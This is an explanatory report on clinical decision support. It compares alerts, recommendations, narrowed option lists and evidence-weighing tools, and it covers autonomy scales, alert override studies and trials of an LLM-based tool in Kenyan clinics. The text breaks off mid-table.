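# Clinical decision support that narrows options and weighs trade-offs, compared with alerts and recommendations: what each leaves to patients and clinicians

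## What clinical decision support does, and the steps of a clinical decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients information, warnings or advice for a decision about a particular patient's care. According to *Clinical Decision Support*, a guide from ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, such software needs medical knowledge in a form that computers can use, information about the individual patient, and a system that combines the two in real time. It can run inside the electronic health record or as a separate application. Pop-up warnings are the best-known form, but the guide also includes order sets (ready-made bundles of tests and treatments for a condition), summaries of patient data, documentation templates and help with diagnosis. A US rule on electronic records, which ONC quotes elsewhere, likewise states that decision support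 "is not simply an alert, notification, or explicit care suggestion".

The simplest everyday example is the drug-interaction check, which shows a warning when, for instance, a clinician prescribes an anti-inflammatory painkiller to someone who takes a blood thinner. *Integration of Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support Into Shared Decision Making* (Desai, Nanji and colleagues, 2023), a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes several other kinds of tools. CHA2DS2-VASc is a score that sorts people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, by their risk of stroke, and clinicians use it when they discuss treatment. DDInteract deals with the same pair of drugs as the warning above. It draws clinical data from the health record, prompts the clinician to ask whether the patient would rather treat the pain with or without medication, and estimates the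 risk of bleeding in the stomach or gut for the different treatments. Joint Insights, for people with arthritis of the knee, sets out the risks and benefits of knee replacement and records how the patient feels about pain relief, recovery and surgical risk. That makes it a patient decision aid, a tool that states the decision, sets out options with their benefits and harms, and helps patients clarify what matters to them.

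### Six steps, from a sore knee to a treatment

Suppose a person's knee arthritis has become severe. Walking hurts, stairs are worse, and the usual painkillers no longer do much. One option is joint replacement, in which a surgeon replaces the worn joint with an artificial one. The other is non-surgical care, which includes exercise, weight loss, medication and injections. Surgery offers a good chance of lasting relief but carries risks and requires a long recovery. Non-surgical care avoids both but may leave the person in pain. Reaching a treatment takes six steps.

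1. Noticing a problem. The patient or the clinician sees that the present treatment is no longer enough.
2. Listing options. Someone works out what could be done for this knee in this person.
3. Estimating outcomes. How likely is each option to relieve the pain, and how likely is it to cause complications?
4. Weighing. How much does relief matter, compared with months of recovery or a small chance of serious harm?
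5. Choosing one option.
6. Carrying it out. The clinician makes the referral or arranges the exercise program, and the treatment follows.

Real consultations go back and forth between these steps, and other authors divide the process differently. Saylor Academy's *Using Data for Efficiency and Effectiveness* summarizes the economist Herbert Simon's four stages as intelligence (is there a problem?), design (what are the alternatives?), choice and implementation. Simon includes the weighing in the choice stage and has no separate stage for estimating outcomes. In medicine, it is useful to separate estimating outcomes from weighing them because they draw on different knowledge. Research on many patients can show how often people still have pain after a knee replacement, but whether a given person should accept that chance depends on the person. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026),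 in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, describe this as a difference between prediction and preference. They argue that a favorable prediction can be a poor guide if the model emphasizes a result that the patient values less, or overlooks the patient's work, caregiving or daily independence.

The knee case is a preference-sensitive decision because it has two or more medically reasonable options and the best one depends on what the patient cares about. *Preference-sensitive care*, a brief from the Dartmouth Atlas Project, a research group that maps differences in medical practice across the United States, contrasts knee replacement with the repair of a broken hip. People with a broken hip are in great pain, the diagnosis is clear, and surgeons everywhere agree on the repair, so its rate varies little from region to region. Rates of knee replacement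 vary far more. The brief attributes this mainly to local medical opinion, because illness and informed preferences are unlikely to change so sharply from one health-care market to the next.

The usual ideal for preference-sensitive decisions is shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient compare the reasonable options together and choose one that fits the patient's informed preferences. Desai and colleagues adopt a three-phase model of this process and place decision support in each phase. In "team talk", clinician and patient recognize that there is a decision to make, and an alert can prompt this. In "option talk", they discuss benefits and risks, and a risk calculator helps. In "decision talk", they discuss what matters most to the patient, and a tool such as the preference module in Joint Insights can collect that information.

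### What each kind of tool takes over

Decision support commonly produces five kinds of output, which enter the six steps at different points. An alert flags a possible problem but does not specify what to do. A recommendation names one course of action to take. A user who goes ahead against an alert or a recommendation overrides it. Narrowing reduces the options a person sees or may choose from but leaves the final choice to that person. An outcome estimate is the probability that a patient like this one will have a given result with a given option. A weighing tool combines such estimates with value weights, which are numbers for how much one outcome matters compared with another.

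| Tool | What the software takes over | What stays with people | In the knee case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Noticing | All the later steps | A warning that the patient's painkiller interacts with a blood thinner |
| Recommendation | Listing, estimating and weighing, up to a proposed choice | Accepting or overriding; carrying out | "Refer for joint replacement" |
| Narrowed list | Part of listing | Estimating, weighing and choosing among the options that remain | A list with surgery and exercise but without injections |
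| Outcome estimate | Estimating, for the outcomes it covers | Listing, weighing, choosing, carrying out | The chance of much less pain a year after surgery |
| Weighing tool | The arithmetic of weighing | Choosing, and supplying the weights if the tool collects them from the patient | A ranking of surgery and exercise that reflects the patient's answers about pain and recovery |

The categories in the table overlap in practice. DDInteract, for example, combines an outcome estimate with questions about preference. A recommendation also involves weighing trade-offs, even when the screen shows no weights. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, compares decision support with a route planner, which picks a road by distance and time because a program can handle those, and ignores the scenery that a driver may care about. A recommendation to operate on a knee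 likewise depends on a judgment of how much pain relief is worth relative to surgical risk. If nobody asked the patient, that judgment came from a guideline panel, a developer or the data used to train the model.

When a system narrows the options, the ones it leaves out get no estimate, and the person choosing never weighs them. Narrowing can therefore affect a decision more than its single step in the table suggests, even though a person still makes the choice. Di Palma and colleagues' definition of a material influence on a decision covers this, because it includes any system output that serves as a reason for selecting, prioritizing or excluding an option.

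Nystrom also distinguishes tools that extend a clinician's abilities from tools that take over some of the clinician's work. A monitor that plots vital signs as a line makes a trend easier to see, but the clinician still interprets it. A diagnostic system that produces its own answer leaves the clinician to check it. An outcome estimate could work either way. A surgeon who forms a view of the knee first can test it against the estimate, but one who starts from the estimate has let the tool take over that step.

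### How much the software decides, and whether it may act

Discussions of "autonomous" medical software often confuse how much of a decision the software makes with whether it may act without a person's approval. Software that recommends a knee replacement carries out nearly every step before the final choice, but nothing happens until a clinician makes the referral. A program that renews a repeat prescription decides very little, because a clinician chose the drug long before, but it may issue the renewal without anyone checking it.

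Early work in human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, ranked automation on a single scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced this with four scales, one for each function that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. One system can automate each function to a different degree. The six steps above divide the work more finely in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) applies the model to medicine and argues that designers should choose the level of automation separately for each activity. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing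 some of it, and can put new demands on them.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 24, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for the question of approval. The level names come from the paper, but the examples below are illustrations.

- A0, informational support: a summary of the patient's X-ray reports and past treatments.
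- A1, advisory decision support: a message that recommends referral to a knee surgeon.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: the software drafts the referral and the pre-operative tests as ready-to-send orders, and a clinician must approve them for this patient before they go out.
- A3, bounded delegated action: the software renews a painkiller prescription within fixed limits, and no clinician approves that particular renewal first.
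- A4, adaptive autonomous management: the software runs a patient's pain treatment over months, changing doses and follow-up as the patient's condition changes.

The most important boundaries are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that a system can execute, and a person must give explicit, informed approval in each case. At A3, that approval is no longer required. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, likewise distinguishes drafting an order set for a clinician's approval from placing the order autonomously. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, also from 2026, similarly places its critical transition where advice becomes delegated execution.

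Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so a single product can have several levels. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* gives the reason in kidney care. An agent might monitor laboratory values and spot missing tests automatically but wait for a clinician's confirmation before taking other actions, depending on how much harm an error could do.

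*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) describes a tool that recognizes a medicine and logs that the user has taken it. In one version, the user must confirm the entry before the tool logs it. In another, the tool logs it immediately and offers an undo. In both versions the user starts the recognition and the software identifies the medicine, so they differ only in when the user can intervene. By Liu and Liu's criterion, the undo version acts without case-by-case authorization, although logging a dose is much less consequential than prescribing a medicine.

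A3 has been tried in practice. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions and has since drafted rules for such systems that depend on whether a licensed provider has reviewed the specific output for the specific person. However, *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (June 2026) describes current deployments as substantially human-supervised.

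Liu and Liu's scale sets a tool's level by who may execute an action and whether a person authorizes it in each case. The software's influence on the decision is only a further description and does not change the level. An interaction warning, a trimmed list of treatments and a firm recommendation to operate can therefore all be rated A1 or below, though they leave very different amounts of the decision to patients and clinicians. Liu and Liu present the scale as a proposal and call for independent tests of whether assessors would agree on a tool's level.

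### Control, and the two kinds of autonomy

Clinicians can also approve a recommendation without having much control over the decision. Formal control is permission to choose otherwise, while effective control is the practical ability to do so, which takes information, time, skill and freedom from penalty. A clinician who may reject any recommendation, but has half a minute per patient and cannot see the data behind the output, has formal control but very little effective control. Di Palma and colleagues call human oversight superficial when the responsible professional lacks training, time, access to system information or the authority to challenge the output. They hold the organization responsible for providing these.

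Patients can lack effective control too. The right to refuse an operation is of limited use to patients who do not know the alternatives. One expert whom Desai and colleagues interviewed recalled many patients who, when asked about their goals, said their goal was whatever their provider told them it should be.

Another obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence is reason to reject it. It can affect even clinicians who have plenty of time and full authority. Di Palma and colleagues write that features such as numerical precision, fluent language and a place inside the health record make an output seem more authoritative than is warranted.

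Control matters to patients and clinicians for different reasons. Patient autonomy means deciding about one's own body and life by one's own values. Clinician autonomy means being free to exercise professional judgment in caring for patients "without undue influence by outside parties or individuals", as the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Seoul on Professional Autonomy and Clinical Independence* (2008) puts it for physicians. The two often support each other, as when a doctor resists an insurer trying to withhold a treatment the patient needs and wants.

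They can also conflict. The 2006 text of the World Medical Association's *International Code of Medical Ethics* requires physicians to exercise independent professional judgment and to respect a competent patient's right to accept or refuse treatment. But patients can only accept or refuse what they are offered, and the clinician's judgment largely determines the offer. The Dartmouth Atlas Project describes an extreme case in the Rapid City, South Dakota, region, where one surgeon performed virtually all the breast cancer surgery. This surgeon strongly favored removing the whole breast and did not offer patients the breast-sparing operation, although trials had found about the same survival with either. Patients could refuse surgery, but they could not choose the breast-sparing operation from that surgeon, and those who did not know it existed could not look for it elsewhere.

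The conflict also arises, less openly, over knee surgery. The Dartmouth brief describes a Canadian study in which physicians examined people from the general population who had knee pain and judged who was suitable for surgery. Only a small minority of the suitable patients told interviewers they wanted an operation. An interview answer is not a considered choice, and some might have changed their minds after a careful talk about the likely results. But a surgeon who goes by clinical need and a patient who goes by the life they want to lead can reach different answers about the same knee without either being mistaken. A decision aid can give the patient more choice, and the surgeon less control over it, by showing an option the surgeon would not have raised, while a list of options that a hospital has shortened in advance can constrain them both.

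## Alerts and recommendations

How much of a decision an alert or recommendation leaves to the clinician depends on what the message covers and on how easy its designers make it to override.

### How an alert fires

Rule-based alert software compares every order with conditions that pharmacists or other specialists wrote in advance, such as "the patient takes a blood thinner and the new order is for an anti-inflammatory". If the record meets a condition, the software shows an alert. The same record always produces the same result, and anyone who can read the rule can see why the alert appeared.

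*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software at a Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders that checks each prescription as soon as the physician has written it. Its rules come from package inserts, guidelines, expert consensus and past prescriptions. Prescriptions that satisfy the rules go straight to pricing and dispensing. In 2024 the system flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions, just under 5% of the total.

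Alerts can fire at the wrong moment or for the wrong patient. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists several that did. One prompted physicians to verify a new patient's home medicines, and it fired whenever a physician opened the task before the pharmacist had finished their part. Another, about suicide risk, used diagnoses such as depression from the patient's long-term problem list but not the reason for the current admission.

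A model-based alert relies on an estimate about the patient instead of a written condition. The model calculates the estimate from patterns in earlier patients' data, and the alert fires when the estimate crosses a threshold. A low threshold catches more real problems but interrupts clinicians with more false alarms. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that identifies infected patients who may be more likely to survive if their drip contains a balanced salt solution instead of ordinary saline. The software then prompts the clinician to change the order, which makes the output a recommendation.

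Large language models make a third kind of trigger possible. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each time the clinician finishes typing in an important field of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a color for severity, a reason for the color and an action to consider, so a single output is both an alert and a recommendation. Penda's staff define green, yellow and red in the model's instructions, with examples, instead of programming numerical thresholds. They adjust the alerts by rewriting that text. An early version gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so they made the instructions more lenient.

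Penda had previously used a rule-based system, in which decision trees in the record reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year of the trees' introduction, alongside other quality work, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. But the trees covered only the conditions that someone had written rules for. The language model can comment on any visit, though it is less predictable, and one clinician complained that it kept changing its approach to treatment.

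### Five grades of pressure

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) divides alerts into interruptive ones, which require a response from the clinician, and passive ones, which do not. Interruptive alerts vary a good deal, and some software changes an order without waiting for a response. The table lists five grades, based on what a clinician must do to keep the original decision.

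| Grade | What appears | What it takes to keep the original decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passive reminder | A note or icon in the record | Nothing |
| Interruptive warning | A pop-up that halts other work | Closing it |
| Warning that requires a reason | A pop-up with a list of reasons or a text box | Choosing or writing a reason |
| Hard stop | A refusal to process the order | Nothing will do it within the software; the clinician must change the order |
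| Default that acts unless cancelled | A filled-in field, or a notice that the software has already changed the order | Noticing the change and reversing it |

One product can combine several grades of alert. In AI Consult, a green tick means no concern, a yellow bell is a reminder that the clinician may open or ignore, and a red pop-up is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The Shanghai system has reminders, warnings that require the physician to revise the prescription or give a reason, and mandatory alerts that block the prescription.

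Only the hard stop takes away clinicians' formal control. They can always override a default, but they have effective control only if they notice what the software has selected.

### How often the clinician's choice changes

Tang and colleagues counted a flagged prescription as intercepted if it never went out. The hospital intercepted 0.99% of the prescriptions that triggered a reminder, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 96.91% of those that triggered a mandatory alert. The system sent more than 52,000 reminders, but they made almost no difference.

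The hospital set the grades by type of problem, broadly keeping the stronger ones for more serious problems. Most warnings concerned a wrong dose, frequency or quantity, while the hospital had downgraded most alerts about a drug's indication (whether it suits the diagnosis) to reminders. A physician who has typed the wrong dose will often agree at once that it is wrong, but one who prescribes a drug outside its listed uses has probably done so on purpose, and might have kept to the decision under a stronger alert too. Some of the gap between 0.99% and 54.2% therefore probably reflects the kind of problem rather than the strength of the alert. The figure for mandatory alerts shows only that the block worked, not whether physicians agreed with it, because the software did not let them issue those prescriptions unrevised.

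*Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* (McErlean, McCollum and colleagues, 2025) collects several randomized trials. In one, researchers in New York divided 180 cardiologists into three groups to see how many of their heart-failure patients would start a recommended drug. One group saw an alert in the patient's chart and could prescribe the drug or enter a reason not to. Another received a monthly message with a link to a list of eligible patients, and the third received nothing. The drug was newly prescribed to 29.6% of patients in the alert group, 15.6% in the message group and 11.7% in the third group. Both prompts concerned the same drug, so the difference between their results comes from how and when the information reached the cardiologist.

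Trials of prescribing alerts have had mixed results. Among 82 cardiologists at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, a passive prompt about statins, which lower cholesterol, changed the share of patients on the right dose by 0.2 percentage points. An interruptive prompt that required a response changed it by 2.4 points, and neither change was statistically significant. For anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation, an alert at a Boston hospital group that let clinicians decline with a reason doubled the rate of new prescriptions within 48 hours, from 7.7% to 15.4%. In 47 English practices, a reminder that also asked for a reason made no significant difference.

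*Effect of Nudges to Clinicians, Patients, or Both to Increase Statin Prescribing* (Adusumalli and Kanter, 2022) summarizes a trial with 158 primary care clinicians and 4,131 patients. Prompts in the health record that made clinicians choose whether to prescribe a statin raised new prescriptions by 5.5 percentage points over usual care. That is a large change, since clinicians in some groups had started statins at fewer than 5% of visits the year before. When patients also received a text message before the appointment, the increase was 7.2 points. Text messages alone made no significant difference.

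The 5.5 points do not reflect the effect of the prompt alone, however. According to Penn Medicine's account of the trial, clinicians in that group also received feedback comparing their prescribing with their colleagues'. An earlier trial by Patel, Kurtzman and colleagues (2018), *Effect of an Automated Patient Dashboard Using Active Choice and Peer Comparison*, also found a modest increase from the combination. According to a review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, this kind of prompt raised statin prescribing only when combined with peer comparison. Clinicians can still decline every prompt, but the comparison adds a different sort of pressure because their prescribing is tracked.

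Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, and 58 reported an improvement, including 8 of the 13 randomized trials and 50 of the 56 other studies. The lower share among randomized trials suggests that weaker designs overstate the benefit of alerts. All four studies that used only passive alerts found a benefit, but none was a randomized trial, so the review does not establish that interruptive alerts work better than passive ones in general.

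A changed prescription also may not improve the patient's health, and fewer than one in six studies in that review measured patient outcomes. *Electronic Health Record Alerts to Improve Lipid Lowering* followed patients after a heart attack as their health system moved from a passive alert to one that clinicians could not dismiss without acting or giving a reason. Prescribing of strong statins and other cholesterol-lowering drugs rose substantially again after the switch, but the share of patients who reached their cholesterol target improved by about the same amount under both alerts.

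Alerts that strongly pressure clinicians can do harm when the rule does not fit the patient. Bell and colleagues describe a randomized trial of a nearly hard stop meant to keep clinicians from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination is dangerous, but some patients need that antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment for some of them and led clinicians to stop warfarin inadvertently in others, and the researchers ended the trial early.

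### Defaults and nudges

A nudge changes how a choice appears without taking any option away, and a default is the most common example. Some default is unavoidable, because a dose field has to start either empty or filled in. A filled-in field saves time when the usual dose is right, but if that dose is wrong for a particular patient, the error goes through unless someone notices.

In Shanghai, prescription-checking software missed double doses of mometasone, a nasal spray for allergies, in children. Adults should have two sprays in each nostril, and children aged 3 to 11 should have one. The ordering software filled in "2" for everyone, meaning two per nostril. The checking software treated this as the total for both nostrils, which is the correct amount for a child, so it raised no alert when physicians left the default unchanged for children. Only pharmacists who understood both the drug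 and the configuration could spot the mismatch. They corrected the rule in April 2024, and the number of these prescriptions that the system flagged rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May.

Over the year, 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions never went out, and this drug accounted for more than a third of everything the system intercepted. Since physicians gave up that dose so readily, most of them had probably never chosen it. Although the record showed a physician's order for every child, the dose came from whoever had set up the dose field.

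Darla and colleagues showed mock alerts to 11 emergency and intensive care clinicians (three physicians, two advanced practice providers and six nurses) to test how they felt about software that acts by default. One version recommended changing the patient's drip fluid and offered two buttons, "accept" and "reject". In the other, the software had already ordered the new fluid, and a clinician who disagreed had to cancel the order. Ten of the 11 preferred the version with buttons. Both versions gave the same medical advice, but on Liu and Liu's proposed scale for delegated action, the first is A2 because it waits for a person's approval, and the second is A3 because it does not.

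The test recorded what clinicians liked, not what they would do on a busy shift. The two versions also differed in more than one feature, and everyone saw them in the same order. Darla and colleagues warn of a "preference-effectiveness paradox", in which clinicians prefer optional alerts but are more likely to miss them. If the new fluid does save lives, some patients would be worse off with the version clinicians preferred.

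In another comparison, eight of the 11 preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Some said they were tired of the term. But clinicians deciding how far to trust a recommendation have reason to want to know its source, and Darla and colleagues acknowledge that the preference conflicts with transparency.

### What an override shows

In older studies, clinicians overrode between 49 and 96% of drug alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives the same range for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many unimportant warnings that they stop reading them. The same article describes a large academic medical center where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which a later review judged clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned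 it to send 75% fewer alerts.

Newer studies of single alerts report lower override rates. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37%) about patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports an override rate of 59.6% for a blood-pressure alert in chronic kidney disease. These figures are not directly comparable with the older range, which covers whole systems of drug alerts, most of them less specific.

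Override rates also varied widely around the averages. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of the painkiller alerts and rheumatologists 57%. The difference was largest between patients who had taken such a drug before, for whom clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts, and everyone else, for whom the rate works out at about 4%. Past use without trouble can be a good reason to continue, especially for a rheumatology patient who has few alternatives left. Clinicians may also continue a drug out of habit, and the override count doesn't show which reason applied.

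The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are only partly informative. Among the 742 overrides of the blood-pressure alert, the most common reason was that the clinician would repeat the measurement, followed by reviewing the chart and discussing the matter with the patient. Together, these three reasons accounted for nearly nine in ten overrides. All three can be good practice, and discussion with the patient is part of shared decision-making, but the software counted each as going against the alert. Clinicians picked these reasons from a list, so some may have chosen whichever was quickest to click. Others wrote their own comments, for example that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that the decision belonged to another physician.

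An override may be a sound judgment about a particular patient or a lapse, so a high override rate does not show that clinicians are deciding freely. Someone who closes forty pop-ups a day without reading them is not judging any of them, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit that carries over to true ones. A high rate does not show carelessness either, since most of the alerts may have been wrong or irrelevant. A low rate could mean that the alerts are good, or that clinicians follow them out of automation bias, lack of time or fear of liability if a patient is harmed after an override. Interpreting either rate requires reviewing individual cases to judge whether the advice was right and whether the clinician had reason to depart from it.

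### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Two studies of AI Consult include reviews of this kind. Penda's clinics rely on clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who deliver much of Kenya's primary care. In the earlier study, Penda randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

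*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomized trial that assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

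After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes both a sizable benefit and no benefit. The direction of the result probably changed after adjustment because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other.

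In the trial, expert reviewers looked at 2,000 visits and more often rated the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the tool, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. Prescribing of antibiotics for fever and of malaria drugs did not differ, nor did patients' satisfaction.

These findings are consistent with the earlier study's because the two studies measured different things. Korom and colleagues' main results concern errors that physicians could see in the notes. Their figures imply that raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet in follow-up calls about a week later, only 4.3% of those patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool, and the difference was not significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks whether or not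 the treatment was ideal, so an unnecessary antibiotic or a missed long-term condition counts as an error but will seldom show up as a treatment failure by day 14.

The trial was also too small to find a modest effect. It was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, and few interventions halve a rate that is already so low. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers linked no harm to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

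Fuller notes may account for part of the earlier improvement, because AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and raters who see only the notes will judge fuller ones more favorably. Those raters also agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the earlier study and helped analyze it. In the later trial, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. That trial's reviewers also rated the diagnoses and plans more highly. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which newer models far surpass, so a current model might do better.

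Pressure from outside the software also mattered. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left the final alert red in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but never displayed. Penda then appointed peer champions, coached clinicians individually and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which was not significant, to 13%. The later trial added no incentives or enforcement. Clinicians had the final say in both studies, but in the first their employer measured how often they overrode the tool.

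Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases, so failing to follow an alert was often a lapse. However, clinicians who do not follow advice have not always decided to reject it. Korom and colleagues describe an infant who died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a recheck of the infant's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician ever saw them, because the pop-ups did not display reliably at that early stage.

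### What alerts and recommendations leave undone

Nearly all of these studies count a success when a clinician stops or starts a prescription, but those counts don't show whether the patient wanted the drug. In Kenya, patients never saw AI Consult's screen. They had learned when they consented that the study involved an AI tool, but they did not know whether their own clinician was using it. Penda had first considered running the model only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. Testing showed that by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check earlier. This made the advice easier to act on, but it also meant that clinicians could settle the plan using the tool before the patient heard any of it.

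An alert also gives little information about the alternatives. In the knee case, the warning about the painkiller and the blood thinner is useful, but a clinician who heeds it still has a patient in pain. The warning does not list other ways to treat the pain or how likely each is to help, and it does not show how much the bleeding risk would rise for this patient. A recommendation to use a different painkiller provides one alternative, but it does not show how that option compares with others unless the tool also gives the evidence for and against. Some patients would accept a small extra risk of bleeding to be able to climb the stairs at home, and others would put up with the pain to avoid that risk, but neither message prompts the clinician to ask what the patient prefers.

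## Giving evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

Alerts and recommendations give clinicians little help in comparing options. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes software for comparing them, called evaluative AI or hypothesis-driven decision support. The user picks a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and the software shows the evidence for and against it without recommending an answer. The user can then do the same for other hypotheses.

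Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then gives reasons, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and points out its strengths and weaknesses. When Miller polled more than 100 people at a talk, all but three preferred Prudence.

### What the user sees

Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing a skin lesion, with seven possible diagnoses. The software highlights the three most likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). If the physician selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen shows the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, color, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color). The physician can then view the evidence for and against melanoma in the same way. *Visual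 Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working web application of this kind for skin cancer images.

That application calculates the evidence with a measure called the weight of evidence, as do Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*. For a finding x and a hypothesis h, it compares how likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

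weight of evidence = log [ P(x given h) / P(x given not h) ]

Suppose that 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed and 10% of the other lesions do (these figures are invented). The ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4, so bleeding has a positive weight and supports the diagnosis. A finding that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, and one that is rarer in basal cell carcinoma has a negative weight. A physician can update the odds of basal cell carcinoma by multiplying them by the ratio, so if they were one to four before, bleeding makes them even.

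The software adds up the weights of all the findings to get a total for each hypothesis. The model that Le and colleagues used treats the findings as independent of one another, which is often untrue in medicine. If a lesion bleeds because the patient scratches it, itching and bleeding are partly the same evidence, and the total counts the shared part twice.

If all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the model would have recommended the one with the highest total. A user who sees the evidence for every hypothesis can therefore often work out the model's recommendation by comparing the totals.

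Evidence for and against suits questions with a true answer, such as what disease a patient has. In the knee case, software could show the evidence for and against arthritis as the cause of the pain. But "have the joint replaced" cannot be true or false. The points for and against it are the likely outcomes, and how much each one counts depends on the patient. In comparing methods, Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help determine how much the people affected care about each outcome.

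### The argument for withholding the answer

Miller's argument has four premises.

1. People tend to accept or reject a recommendation without thinking much about it.
2. People who choose a hypothesis and see the evidence on both sides of it think about the decision itself.
3. People who think about the decision in this way decide better.
4. Because users choose which hypotheses to examine, and no answer is on the screen, control of the decision stays with them.

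Miller supports the first premise with experiments in which people followed wrong recommendations (over-reliance) or dismissed right ones (under-reliance). Explanations often failed to help, apparently because people paid them little attention. Miller notes that the participants were mostly members of the public with little at stake. However, the trade publication DHInsights (August 2026) reported on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which both primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from images. In some situations, adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation did more harm than good, possibly because the explanation was too persuasive.

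The second and third premises rest on research into how experts think without software. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found that experts use intuition to reach a few likely options and then test them one at a time. Miller also cites J. W. Rudolph's 2003 study of anesthesiology residents. Residents who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from residents who committed to an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people evidence against their own hypothesis, but it does not establish that they will use that evidence when software presents it.

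### Experiments with lay people

Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 people recruited online. Participants saw six features of a house and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. One group also saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, with no prediction. The model was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

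| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right | Brier score |
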